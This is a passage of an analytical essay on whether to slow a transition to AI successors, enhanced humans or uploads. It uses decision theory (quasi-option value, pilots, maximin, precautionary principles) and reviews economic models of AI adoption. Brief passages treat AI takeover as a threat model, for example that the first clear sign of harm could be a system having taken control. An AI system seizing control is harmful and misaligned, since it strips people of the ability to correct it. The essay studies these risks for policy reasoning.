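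Some economists instead call the 38 in the base example the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, recommends subtracting the better of the two immediate commitments from the value of waiting, which gives 38. The chapter also quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and co-authors on the common mistake of treating quasi-option value as an extra benefit, like clean water or timber, that an analyst can estimate separately and add to the total. Comparing 60 with 22 already takes learning into account, so adding 48 to the value of waiting would count it twice.

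There is little evidence about how large such values are in practice. According to the OECD, a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. A survey of only 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, suggested a larger effect. Respondents appeared to want compensation for committing themselves now instead of learning for another year, equal to more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. We can infer little about the transition from either result, but together they suggest that nobody should assume the value of waiting is large without calculating it.

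### When the information may be wrong

So far, people who wait have learned the whole truth. Suppose instead that they get a report which says either "good" or "bad" and is right with probability q, whichever is the case. If they follow the report, they will go when the transition is good and the report is right, and also when the transition is bad and the report is wrong. Waiting is then worth

(0.6 × q × 100) − (0.4 × (1 − q) × 120) = 108q − 48.

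At q = 1, this gives the earlier figure of 60, and at q = 0.8, it gives 38.4. At the lower value, by Bayes' rule, a report of "good" raises the probability of a good transition from 60 to about 86 per cent, and a report of "bad" lowers it to about 27 per cent, so people have good reason to act on the report.

A less reliable report may not be worth following. Going in the second period is better than staying as we are whenever the probability of a good transition is above 120 ÷ 220, or about 54.5 per cent. People initially put that probability at 60 per cent. If q is 0.55, a report of "bad" lowers it only to about 55.1 per cent, so they would go anyway. For a bad report to change their minds, q must exceed 60 ÷ 108, or about 0.556. Below that, waiting is worth 12, the same as with no report. Graham-Tomasi likewise argues in the 1985 paper that the prospect of learning should not affect people's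 original decision if they cannot discover that it was mistaken.

Information that is good enough to change the decision may still not be worth waiting for. Going now is worth 22, so waiting is better only if 108q − 48 is more than 22, which means q must be above about 0.648.

| Probability that the report is right | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 0 | Go now |
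| 0.60 | 16.8 | 4.8 | Go now |
| 0.70 | 27.6 | 15.6 | Wait |
| 0.80 | 38.4 | 26.4 | Wait |
| 1.00 | 60 | 48 | Wait |

When q is 0.6, people gain information worth 4.8 but give up 10 to get it. A defender of delay therefore has to argue that the new knowledge could reverse the decision and would be reliable enough to justify the wait, not just that we will know more later. An accuracy of 65 per cent is probably a modest requirement for some engineering questions, but it is more demanding for the question of whether our descendants will live well in a form that nobody has yet experienced. If an order to stop might fail, the information would have to be even more accurate.

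The threshold also depends on people's initial beliefs. If they thought good and bad transitions equally likely, going now would be worth 10 + 50 − 60 = 0, and waiting for the same kind of report and following it would be worth 110q − 60. Waiting would never be worse than going now, because they could still stay as they are, and it would be strictly better if q were above about 0.545. People who are nearly undecided can use much weaker evidence than people who already lean strongly one way.

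### From wilderness to humanity

In the corn example, the same planner waits in the first period and decides in the second, applying one set of preferences on the public's behalf in both. Fisher and Hanemann suggest that an economist might measure quasi-option value by asking her how much she would pay for the information. Real planners retire, and a later public may care more or less about wild land. But developing a valley does not usually change what its planners are, and the thing being changed is not also the judge of whether the project succeeded.

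The decision about the transition would probably pass from one generation to another, and from people to partly altered people or machines. Suppose those who inherit it would make the transition whatever the evidence showed. By their predecessors' standards, waiting would then be worth 12 rather than 60, so the predecessors would do better to go now and get 22, even though full information was coming. Waiting is worth 60 to them only if their successors will refuse a transition that the predecessors would have thought bad.

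For a single planner, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals the value of information, as in the base example, unless going ahead later would be the best plan even without learning. *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, by Fujii and Ishikawa, shows that the two can also differ when several decision-makers have to take account of what the others will do. For example, a country that waits has to consider whether its rivals will use the information or take advantage of the delay.

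The measure of value may change as well. Suppose present people value the bad transition at −120, but those who had gone through it would value it at +80. By the changed people's standards, both outcomes are better than staying as we are, so information about which will happen has no value. To them, going now is worth 10 + 60 + 32 = 102 and waiting is worth 92. Quasi-option value has fallen from 48 to 0, although the forecasts are the same.

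Present people might be unsure whose standard is right and give each an even chance. The outcome they call bad would then have an average value of −20. Going ahead now would be worth 62, and waiting only to learn which outcome will happen would be worth 60. If waiting also revealed which standard was right, people could refuse the transition only when it was bad by that standard, and waiting would be worth 76. The case for waiting would then depend on moral learning, because factual learning alone would not make up for the delay.

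But this calculation averages −120 on one scale with +80 on another, as if they were in the same unit. Fisher and Hanemann could compare corn with development because their planner was willing to value both in dollars. There is no agreed unit for comparing a human life, judged by human standards, with the life of a very different successor, judged by its own.

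## What waiting teaches and what only trying teaches

In the base example, people who waited knew by the second period whether the transition was good, without trying any part of it. Premise 3 makes a similar assumption about the real world, and how plausible it is depends on what people want to know. Even people who are sure to learn more do not always have a reason to wait.

### When the prospect of learning favours restraint

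A person who expects to learn more may keep her options open so that she can use the information. Or she may act more boldly now, because she expects to make better decisions later and so worries less about the future. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when each reaction is right by comparing decision-makers who start with the same beliefs and differ only in how much they will learn before their second decision.

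When the first choice is all or nothing, better information can only favour restraint, because people who have fully committed cannot use it. Epstein proves a similar result for a planner who can pave any part of some farmland but can never restore it, a case much like Graham-Tomasi's wilderness. But the prospect of learning more affects how much she paves at first only if what she learns could determine whether she later paves more or stops. So research that could only show whether a transition would be bad or dreadful is no reason to delay it.

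Epstein's general condition concerns the later benefit of having held back slightly more at the start. That benefit depends on what people believe by then, and better information spreads their possible later beliefs further apart. If the benefit is a convex function of those beliefs, this raises its average, and learning favours restraint. If the function is concave, learning favours a bigger first step. If it is neither, the effect of learning depends on the details of the information.

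Even an irreversible choice can fail the condition. Epstein considers a woman who divides her wealth between three periods and will get news about the return on her savings before the second period. She can't get back what she spends at the start. Yet the prospect of more informative news makes her save more only if her relative risk aversion is below 1. This number measures how quickly extra money loses value to her as she gets richer, and at 1, every doubling of her consumption is worth the same to her. Above 1, she saves less, because the news will make her future more secure.

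Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied harm that builds up. In their model, a society consumes something that may prove toxic, and part of what it consumes early is still there to do damage later. For several standard types of preference and risk, they prove that better information makes the society consume less at first if and only if

P ≥ 2A.

If v(c) is the value of consuming c, then A is −v″/v′, which measures how much people dislike risk. P, which economists call prudence, is −v‴/v″ and measures how strongly an uncertain future makes people save. When relative risk aversion is constant, the condition holds only if it is 1 or less. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the condition holds.

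Irreversibility strengthens the case for restraint. In one simulation, where the condition holds, the best initial consumption falls from 10 units with no learning to 4 with the most informative research considered. That figure is less than 2 if the society also cannot remove the toxin faster than it decays. But when people dislike risk more, the two effects conflict, and better information sometimes raises initial consumption even though the damage is irreversible.

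Economists disagree about how much this matters. Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that learning favours restraint in more cases than economists generally recognise, and that it does so whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

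The base example satisfies this last condition because people who go ahead can't use what they learn, but a gradual transfer of work to machines may not satisfy it. Suppose a society will know in ten years how many human skills it needs to keep. It might hand over more work in the meantime, planning to retrain people if it has gone too far. Whether that would be reckless depends on how well retraining works.

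### Learning that comes with time alone

Economists who apply these ideas to AI give opposite advice about speed, largely because they assume different things about where information comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns by waiting. Each of the economy's many sectors can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would arrive at a random time and damage every sector using that technology. Some of those sectors could not switch back to the old one.

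Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming. If that probability starts at 20 per cent, and a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, it falls to about 8 per cent after 20 uneventful years. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being trapped with it. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt it first, and adoption typically speeds up as confidence grows.

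The working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), gives a numerical example using those probabilities. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, but almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

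Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a more capable technology more slowly. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and people lose little from a short delay when output grows almost as fast as they discount the future. But the household in their model lives forever, so nobody dies while waiting for the benefits, which is the loss from delay that Bostrom stresses.

Under the formula behind the example, no sector should adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years in the 2.6 per cent case, or the first 9 in the 3.8 per cent case. After that, each sector switches completely, but at different times. Adoption is gradual across the economy because some sectors could do more damage than others. If they all carried the same risk, they would all wait and then switch on the same day.

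Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption is best because it enables more learning. In their model, though, society learns just as fast if no sector adopts the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In the working paper, they concede that early adoption might help learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

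### Learning that comes only from use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) assumes instead that regulators discover harms only by watching AI in use. Faster adoption is then generally better, because the harms come to light sooner. The case is stronger if people can reverse the adoption.

The conference manuscript, Gans (2024), sets out a two-period model. Using the technology brings a benefit b, but with probability p it is harmful and also causes damage d, which is larger than b. People adopt a share x in the first period. If the technology is harmful, x is also their chance of finding out before the second period, so a larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm.

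Suppose that people cannot undo what they have adopted, and that they will adopt the rest in the second period unless they discover harm. If β is the weight they give to the second period, the plan is worth

(x + β)(b − pd) + βp(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The first term is what people would get if they learned nothing, and the second is the gain from learning. They find harm with probability p × x, and finding it saves them d − b on the share 1 − x that they have not yet adopted. The gain is largest when they adopt half. It is zero if they adopt nothing, because they learn nothing, and also if they adopt everything, because the discovery comes too late to save them anything.

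The table shows how much people should adopt in the first period if b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9. In the last column, they learn by waiting instead, through laboratory research that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting harm if the technology is harmful.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
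| 15% | All | All | All | All |
| 25% | All | All | 78% | None |
| 36% | None | All | 44% | None |
| 45% | None | All | None | None |

If people can reverse the adoption of a technology, they should adopt it even at a 45 per cent probability of harm. They should expect to lose 0.35 in the first period, but what they learn will be worth about 0.5 in the second. If they cannot reverse it, learning by doing makes optimists more careful, so at a 25 per cent probability of harm they hold back some of what they would otherwise have adopted in full. It also makes moderate pessimists bolder, so at 36 per cent they try some of a technology they would otherwise have refused.

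With learning by waiting, the best first step in this example is always to adopt the technology fully or not at all. Gans also finds that if people learn by waiting and can reverse the adoption, the prospect of learning shouldn't change their first step. They can use the technology while the research goes on and give it up if the results are bad.

Gans thinks laboratory evidence works best when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they often do in tests of physical products. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but have broad effects once everyone uses it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends running more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than a pause.

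In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model an experiment in which a developer releases an algorithm to a limited group before deciding on a full release. They cite the example of Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. In their model, such trials are valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. The model also allows the harm seen in a short trial to differ from the long-run harm, so a successful trial leaves some doubt.

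Learning by doing through faster adoption helps only with harms that people can detect while they are still small. Gans's two-period model leaves out this limit because its planner always survives to use what she has learned. If the first clear sign of harm from an AI system were that it had taken control, people would learn of the danger too late to act on it.

### Learning from both

Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose adaptive speed limit caps how much a developer may scale up a technology in each period, put both kinds of learning into one model. What people know depends on how far the developer has scaled up and how much time has passed. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting postpones the benefits.

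The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo give the example of a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time. A genetic edit that raised the risk of dementia at 70 would have this kind of side effect. The first gene-edited children, born in 2018, will turn 70 in 2088. Waiting without editing any embryos would never reveal the effect, and editing a million more would not reveal it sooner.

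To set the limit, the regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she ran it herself and knew only what is public. She lets the developer go slower than that but not faster. This is safe because the developer knows at least as much as she does and is, if anything, more eager to continue. If the developer stops early, it probably has a reason she would accept too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of all the rules with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

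Under the theorem, the "speed limit" can rise gradually, or it can stay where it is for years and then jump. The choice depends on how people learn. If all the useful information came from waiting, the regulator might pause development by setting the limit at zero until the evidence arrived. If people could learn only by scaling up, she would have to let the developer start.

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, until people could be confident that the effects would be positive. Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider that call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal about the benefits and dangers by scaling. This is fair evidence that people learned by doing, but weaker evidence that the next step will be safe, because people can't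 learn what a more capable system would do by watching one that is unable to cause a disaster.

### The value of a pilot

A pilot can be added to the base example. Suppose that waiting alone reveals nothing, and that people learn whether the transition is good only after making a tenth of it. That tenth goes ahead uninformed, with the expected value of going now. The other nine-tenths wait and then decide with full information. The pilot is worth

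(0.1 × 22) + (0.9 × 60) = 56.2.

The pilot is worth 56.2, far more than going now (22) or waiting uninformed (12). But if waiting brought the same information without a pilot, waiting would be worth 60. The pilot would then be worth 3.8 less than waiting, because it sends a tenth ahead before the result is known.

Pessimists can want a pilot too. If the probability of a good transition is 40 per cent instead of 60, going now is worth −22, and people who expected to learn nothing would refuse the transition permanently. A pilot is still worth (0.1 × −22) + (0.9 × 40) = 33.8.

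Option value therefore supports gradual change only where people must make part of the change to learn about the rest. Where the information comes with time or from research, option value supports pausing and then deciding on the whole change. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, find the same contrast in a model of land development, where the value of waiting always leads to complete preservation or complete development at first, but the value of testing often leads to partial development.

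This rule has exceptions. People who learn by waiting may still reasonably go step by step if some uses are much more dangerous than others, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, or if the first steps bring most of the benefit. In these cases, though, they have reason to take the early steps because those steps are safer or more rewarding, not because they will learn from them.

A pilot should also be no bigger than necessary. If people had to make half the transition to learn the truth, the pilot would be worth only 41. But a pilot that is too small may reveal nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning rises with the pilot's size until it reaches certainty. On one version of their formula, a pilot half the size needed for certainty has a 71 per cent chance of being informative. In the base example, a pilot covering a twentieth of the transition would then be worth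 about 45.

All these figures apply only if people can make a tenth of a transition without affecting the other nine-tenths. A country could offer an enhancement to a tenth of its adults, but nobody could learn what a superintelligence would do by building a tenth of one. The first tenth may also put pressure on everyone else to follow before the results are known, for example if enhanced workers took the best jobs. With an even chance of this, the value of the pilot falls from 56.2 to 39.1, halfway to the value of going now.

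A pilot may also teach the others nothing relevant to their own choice. If a tenth of the population went ahead and this happened, the pilot would be worth (0.1 × 22) + (0.9 × 12) = 13, which is less than going now. A pilot could easily leave the most important questions about the transition unanswered in this way.

### Whether successors are conscious

People who would accept AI successors only if they were conscious have an obvious reason to find out first whether they are. Building more such systems may not help them find out. An AI system that has learned from human writing can describe pain or delight whether or not it feels anything. Suppose 90 per cent of conscious systems and 80 per cent of unconscious ones would claim to be conscious. Someone who thought a system was 50 per cent likely to be conscious should raise that to only about 53 per cent on hearing the claim. Asking a million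 copies of the same system would hardly help, because they would all give the same answer for the same reason.

Theories of consciousness might help more, but they have conflicting implications for machines. Under the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Global workspace theory, which began with the psychologist Bernard Baars, instead ties consciousness to how a system shares information among its parts, so a suitable program might be conscious.

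Researchers can test such theories against each other in human beings, who can usually say what they experience. This doesn't require handing power to machines, so to the extent that it works, it is learning by waiting, and it supports a pause before succession rather than a gradual handover. It may not work well, because a theory that explains human brains may still leave open which of their features matter in something built differently. The research might then fall short of the 65 per cent accuracy that made a report worth waiting for in the base example.

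### Whether a person survives uploading

Uploading raises a practical question and a philosophical one. The practical question is whether the copy works and has the original's memories, skills and character. Researchers could learn much about this from worms, flies and mice. Eventually they would have to scan a human being, but a few volunteers might be enough, and people who were already dying would have the least to lose.

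Even a successful trial would not settle the philosophical question of whether an upload is the original person or only a copy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's psychology, which an upload could provide. Other philosophers think that a person is a living organism and that a destructive scan would therefore kill her. Both sides could agree that an upload had worked perfectly and still disagree about whether anyone had died.

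When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and about 28 per cent favoured survival. More uploads would not be evidence for either side, though they might change what people find natural to believe. Further argument might support one side, and it needs only time. But philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades without agreeing, so a pause of five or ten years is unlikely to produce an answer.

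Someone who regards the question as open can act sensibly even if philosophers never answer it. She could support uploading methods that leave the brain alive, or wait to upload until she is close to death, when she has less to lose if the upload is only a copy.

### Whether changed people are better off

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that a pilot could show whether enhanced or merged people live better lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about most. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and tell you that they love it, but that a human cannot understand what it is like.

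Paul argues that people facing such a choice can't make it in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for them. They don't know what one of the outcomes is like, and they may judge it differently once they experience it. More time to think would not help. Paul thinks people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

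That may suit an adult who chooses for herself. It is harder to apply to parents who edit an embryo, because they would be satisfying their own curiosity with somebody else's life. The edited child would not go through a transformation. She would know only the edited life, and her parents know only the unedited one, so none of them could compare the two from experience.

Richard Pettigrew replied to Paul in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that a person can treat the value of an unfamiliar experience as one more unknown. She can use what vampires report to estimate how likely she is to enjoy life as a vampire, without having to imagine it. If he is right, a pilot can provide useful evidence even to people who will never understand what the change is like, though that evidence is only as reliable as the participants' reports.

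Many people who have been transformed will have lived both ways, which gives them an advantage in judging the change. John Stuart Mill relied on such people in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by those who know both. But they judge the change from one side of it, which can affect their verdict. Surgeons can sometimes reverse a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that lets the bowel empty into a bag. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), by Dylan Smith and colleagues, found that former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, though both groups had lived with one. The former patients may have remembered it as worse than it was, or the current patients may have adapted to it.

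The first people to merge with machines would probably be those who most liked the idea, so their satisfaction would be little evidence of how everyone else would feel. Researchers could choose participants at random from a wide pool of volunteers, but they could not ethically include people who refused.

The organisers of a pilot could make its evidence more reliable by asking participants to write down, before the change, what would count as a bad result. Participants could not then lower the standard later without anyone noticing. Some could return to their old condition and judge the change again. Researchers could also record outcomes that depend less on personal judgment, such as illness, lasting friendships and how many people ask to leave. These measures could reveal that something had gone wrong, though they would not show what the new life is like.

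The organisers could also change one faculty at a time. People with better memories but their old tastes and loyalties are well placed to judge whether a better memory is worth having. If the organisers altered memory, mood and ambition at once, nobody with the old standards would have experience of the new life. Anyone who wants to learn therefore has a reason to proceed in small steps, even if they could make the whole change at once.

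Small steps have their own weakness, because each group of witnesses judges only the latest step, by standards that earlier steps have altered. Everyone might sincerely approve of the step they took, yet the series might end somewhere the people who began it would have refused to go. To guard against this, some people would have to remain unchanged throughout and compare each stage with the starting point, but they would be judging ways of life they had not experienced.

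## Precaution when both acting and waiting can do permanent harm

People in the base example knew that the transition had a 60 per cent chance of being good, and they expected to learn more if they waited. We often have to decide without either advantage. A hiker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom may have no idea how likely it is to be poisonous and no way to find out. Leaving it alone has no quasi-option value, because she will learn nothing. She would still be foolish to eat the mushroom if she has sandwiches in her bag.

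The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against grave harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. In the Rio Declaration, a weak version adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds such versions sensible, but they only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. Stronger versions, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry", require caution until somebody has established that an activity is safe.

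It matters to the argument about slowness whether a rule would let people go ahead after a delay, because under some rules they would have the same reason to refuse in a thousand years as they have today.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas observed that earlier ethics took the human condition as "given once for all". Technology has ended that assumption. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, summarises Jonas's view that our power to alter ourselves now grows exponentially while our power to foresee the results tends to shrink. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas concluded that when so much is at stake, people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to one of bliss.

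One reason he gave was that technology compresses evolution's countless small steps into a few enormous ones. Most evolutionary changes fail, but each failure harms only a few individuals, so life as a whole survives. A mistake in an enormous technological step may leave nobody to correct it. Another reason was that technological change gathers momentum. People take the first step freely, but by the time they see where it leads, they may depend on it too heavily to turn back.

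Another reason for caution is that anyone who proposes to improve humanity must trust human beings to know what an improvement is. If evolution has given us faculties good enough to judge this, they are too valuable to risk, and if it hasn't, we are not fit to redesign ourselves.

Jonas turns this caution into a prohibition by adding the premise that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". He accepts that almost everything we do puts other people's interests at some risk, and that a leader may stake a nation's future to save it from something worse. But he holds that nobody may take such a gamble merely to make life better.

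The comparison with evolution supports going slowly, because the concern is that the steps are too large. The prohibition supports refusing, because no amount of waiting would make it acceptable to risk humanity's essence, and a deep enough transformation changes that essence even if everything goes to plan. Waiting could help only if people learned which human traits are essential and found that a particular change would not affect them.

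Evolution is also a doubtful model of prudence. Biologists estimate that more than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct, so evolution's small steps have kept life going without protecting any particular species. Some technology also proceeds by small steps. Parents who choose among their own embryos, for instance, select from combinations of genes that could have arisen anyway.

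### Choosing the best worst case

Someone who cannot estimate probabilities can still compare the worst result of each option and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. It is absurd as a general guide. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that it would forbid flying to another city for a much better job, because the plane might crash.

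Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, tried to rescue the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when it applies. He took three conditions from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and added the last one himself:

1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
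3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The threats they consider are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet the first two conditions, because she knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the job. The hiker with sandwiches meets all four, but a starving hiker doesn't, because her cautious option doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome.

The first condition plausibly holds for the transition, because experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI takeover. The third and fourth hold for anyone who considers extinction a realistic outcome. The second is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may be satisfied with human life as it is, but someone with an incurable disease is more like the starving hiker.

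If all the conditions hold, we can apply maximin to the base example without using its probabilities.

| | If the transition is good | If the transition is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 110 | −110 |
| Refuse permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 100 | 0 |
| Wait and follow a report that may be wrong | 100 or 0 | 0 or −120 |

Refusing permanently and waiting for the truth both guarantee at least 0, so they rank equally under maximin, but it would be perverse not to prefer waiting, which might also bring 100. People who follow a fallible report, however, could end up with −120. Under maximin, they should refuse permanently even if the report is 99 per cent reliable, because a small chance of error still leaves the worst case at −120.

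Under Gardiner's fourth condition, people could leave a bad transition out of the comparison and go ahead if research showed that it was no longer a realistic threat. His principle can therefore justify a delay, but usually a much longer one than quasi-option value would. In the base example, a report that was right 65 per cent of the time was worth waiting for, whereas under Gardiner's principle people would have to wait until the evidence had all but ruled out disaster.

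### Paying to freeze the status quo

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, a rule much closer to quasi-option value. Under it, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In his 2018 paper on irreparable losses, he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in.

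This rule supports slowing down but not permanent refusal. The reason to keep the option open is to use what is learned in the meantime, so that reason ends once no more information is coming. In the base example, waiting reduces value by 10 and full information adds 48. If a period of research has only some chance of producing the answer, and otherwise reveals nothing, the freeze is worthwhile only when that chance is above 10 ÷ 48, or about 21 per cent. A government that kept renewing a freeze after research had stalled would need another justification.

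It is also hard to know how much to give up to keep an option open. The rule is meant for regulators who lack information about probabilities, but the 21 per cent comes from a calculation that uses them. Without probabilities, regulators can decide that an option is worth something, but not whether it is worth a 1 per cent loss of growth or a generation of slower medical progress.

Sunstein adds a separate principle for catastrophic risks, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. It applies even when we don't expect to learn more by waiting, so it could support a refusal that lasts as long as the threat does.

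### Searle's Wager

Worst-case reasoning can also guide an individual. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar used it against destructive uploading, in an argument modelled on Pascal's case for believing in God. He relied on John Searle, who had argued in 1980 that a man who knew no Chinese could answer questions in it by following written rules for matching symbols. Searle concluded that a computer can run a program for conversation without understanding anything. Agar's argument, which he calls "Searle's Wager", runs as follows:

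1. Searle may be right that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.
2. If he is right, destructive uploading kills the person and replaces her with a machine that has no conscious thoughts.
3. If he is wrong, someone who refuses to upload still loses fairly little, because other technologies will be able to give her a long and healthy life.
4. She therefore risks far more by uploading than by refusing, and should refuse.

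The third premise matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a person could expect 1,400 good years as an upload, or 1,000 as a biological human with excellent medicine. She should refuse to upload if the chance that uploading would kill her exceeds 1 − (1,000 ÷ 1,400), or about 29 per cent. If medicine could give her only 40 years, she should refuse only if that chance exceeds 97 per cent. The wager is therefore strongest when other kinds of enhancement have advanced quickly, which makes it an odd argument for slowing the transition as a whole.

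Agar thinks that even a small chance that Searle is right should put people off uploading. Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that such a principle can't guide anyone, because too many ordinary actions might lead to death. Agar can answer that we cross roads because the danger is tiny and the benefit is real, whereas professional philosophers are deeply divided about uploading. But that answer depends on weighing probabilities against benefits, and a person with little time left may weigh them and decide to upload.

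The wager supports refusal for as long as the philosophical question stays open, which could be forever. But it gives no reason to avoid a scan that leaves the brain alive, or to slow down other changes people make to themselves.

### When caution points both ways

A rule against risking grave harm gives no guidance when every option risks it. Sunstein calls the strong precautionary principle paralysing for this reason. If a government requires years of tests before it approves a drug, it protects patients from an unsafe medicine, but other patients may die waiting for a safe one. The rule seems to support long testing only if we ignore the patients who are waiting.

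Climate economists met a similar problem when they applied the idea of irreversibility to greenhouse gases. With wild land, only development was irreversible, but here both pollution that stays in the air for centuries and spending on equipment to prevent it are irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, showed that these are reasons for opposite policies. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves serious, or to invest less in controlling pollution, in case it doesn't.

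Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, studied this conflict in a model of a pollutant that builds up, decays slowly and varies randomly. A planner can pay a one-time, unrecoverable sum to cut emissions permanently, and must decide how high the pollution should be before she pays.

When random variation in pollution is small, a little more of it can make it right to cut emissions either earlier or later, depending on factors such as the cost of the cut and how fast the pollutant decays. When the variation is large enough, it is right to cut emissions at once. Damage in this model rises faster than the amount of pollution, so greater uncertainty increases the expected damage but not the cost of the cut. Saphores and Carr report that Pindyck reached a different result by assuming uncertainty about how much the damage will matter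 to people, rather than about how much pollution there will be. In that case, more uncertainty is a reason to postpone the cut.

So uncertainty does not always favour the side that calls itself cautious. In Saphores and Carr's model, it favours accepting a fixed loss to avoid one that could grow very large. To use this result, a defender of slowness would have to show that delay would do limited harm and that a bad transition could do almost unlimited damage. Advocates of speed deny that the harm from delay is limited, arguing that it would permanently deprive people now alive of something enormous.

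### The deaths that delay would bring

Bostrom makes this argument in his 2026 paper on behalf of people now alive. In his simplest calculation, they should accept any risk below about 97 per cent that a launch would kill everyone.

This threshold assumes that medicine extends the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the average rose only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. The threshold also assumes that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent, because most of the extra centuries then count for very little.

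The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall as safety work advances. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate now and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The best delay is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. Here m₀ is 1 ÷ 40 and m₁ is 1 ÷ 1,400. People should wait as long as the next improvement in safety will save more expected life than they lose to ordinary deaths in the meantime.

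The formula implies that people should stop waiting and launch once the risk of killing everyone falls to a certain level. If safety work halves the risk each year, they should launch at about 3 per cent. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, they should launch at about 19 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at about 69 per cent, because too many of them would die while waiting for it to fall much further.

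The table gives some of the delays Bostrom calculates. In the last column, people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before.

| Risk today | Falls 50% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 1% a year | Falls 1% a year, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 years | 8 months | No delay | No delay |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 9.4 years | No delay | 29 years |
| 80% | 4.6 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years | 76 years |

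In his full table without discounting, an immediate launch is best in 19 of the 49 combinations, and a delay of less than ten years is best in another 21. These counts are weaker evidence for short delays than they seem, because they partly reflect which combinations he chose, and in three of the seven rows the risk falls by at least half every year, a pace nobody has shown to be possible. With discounting and slow progress, some of the delays last centuries.

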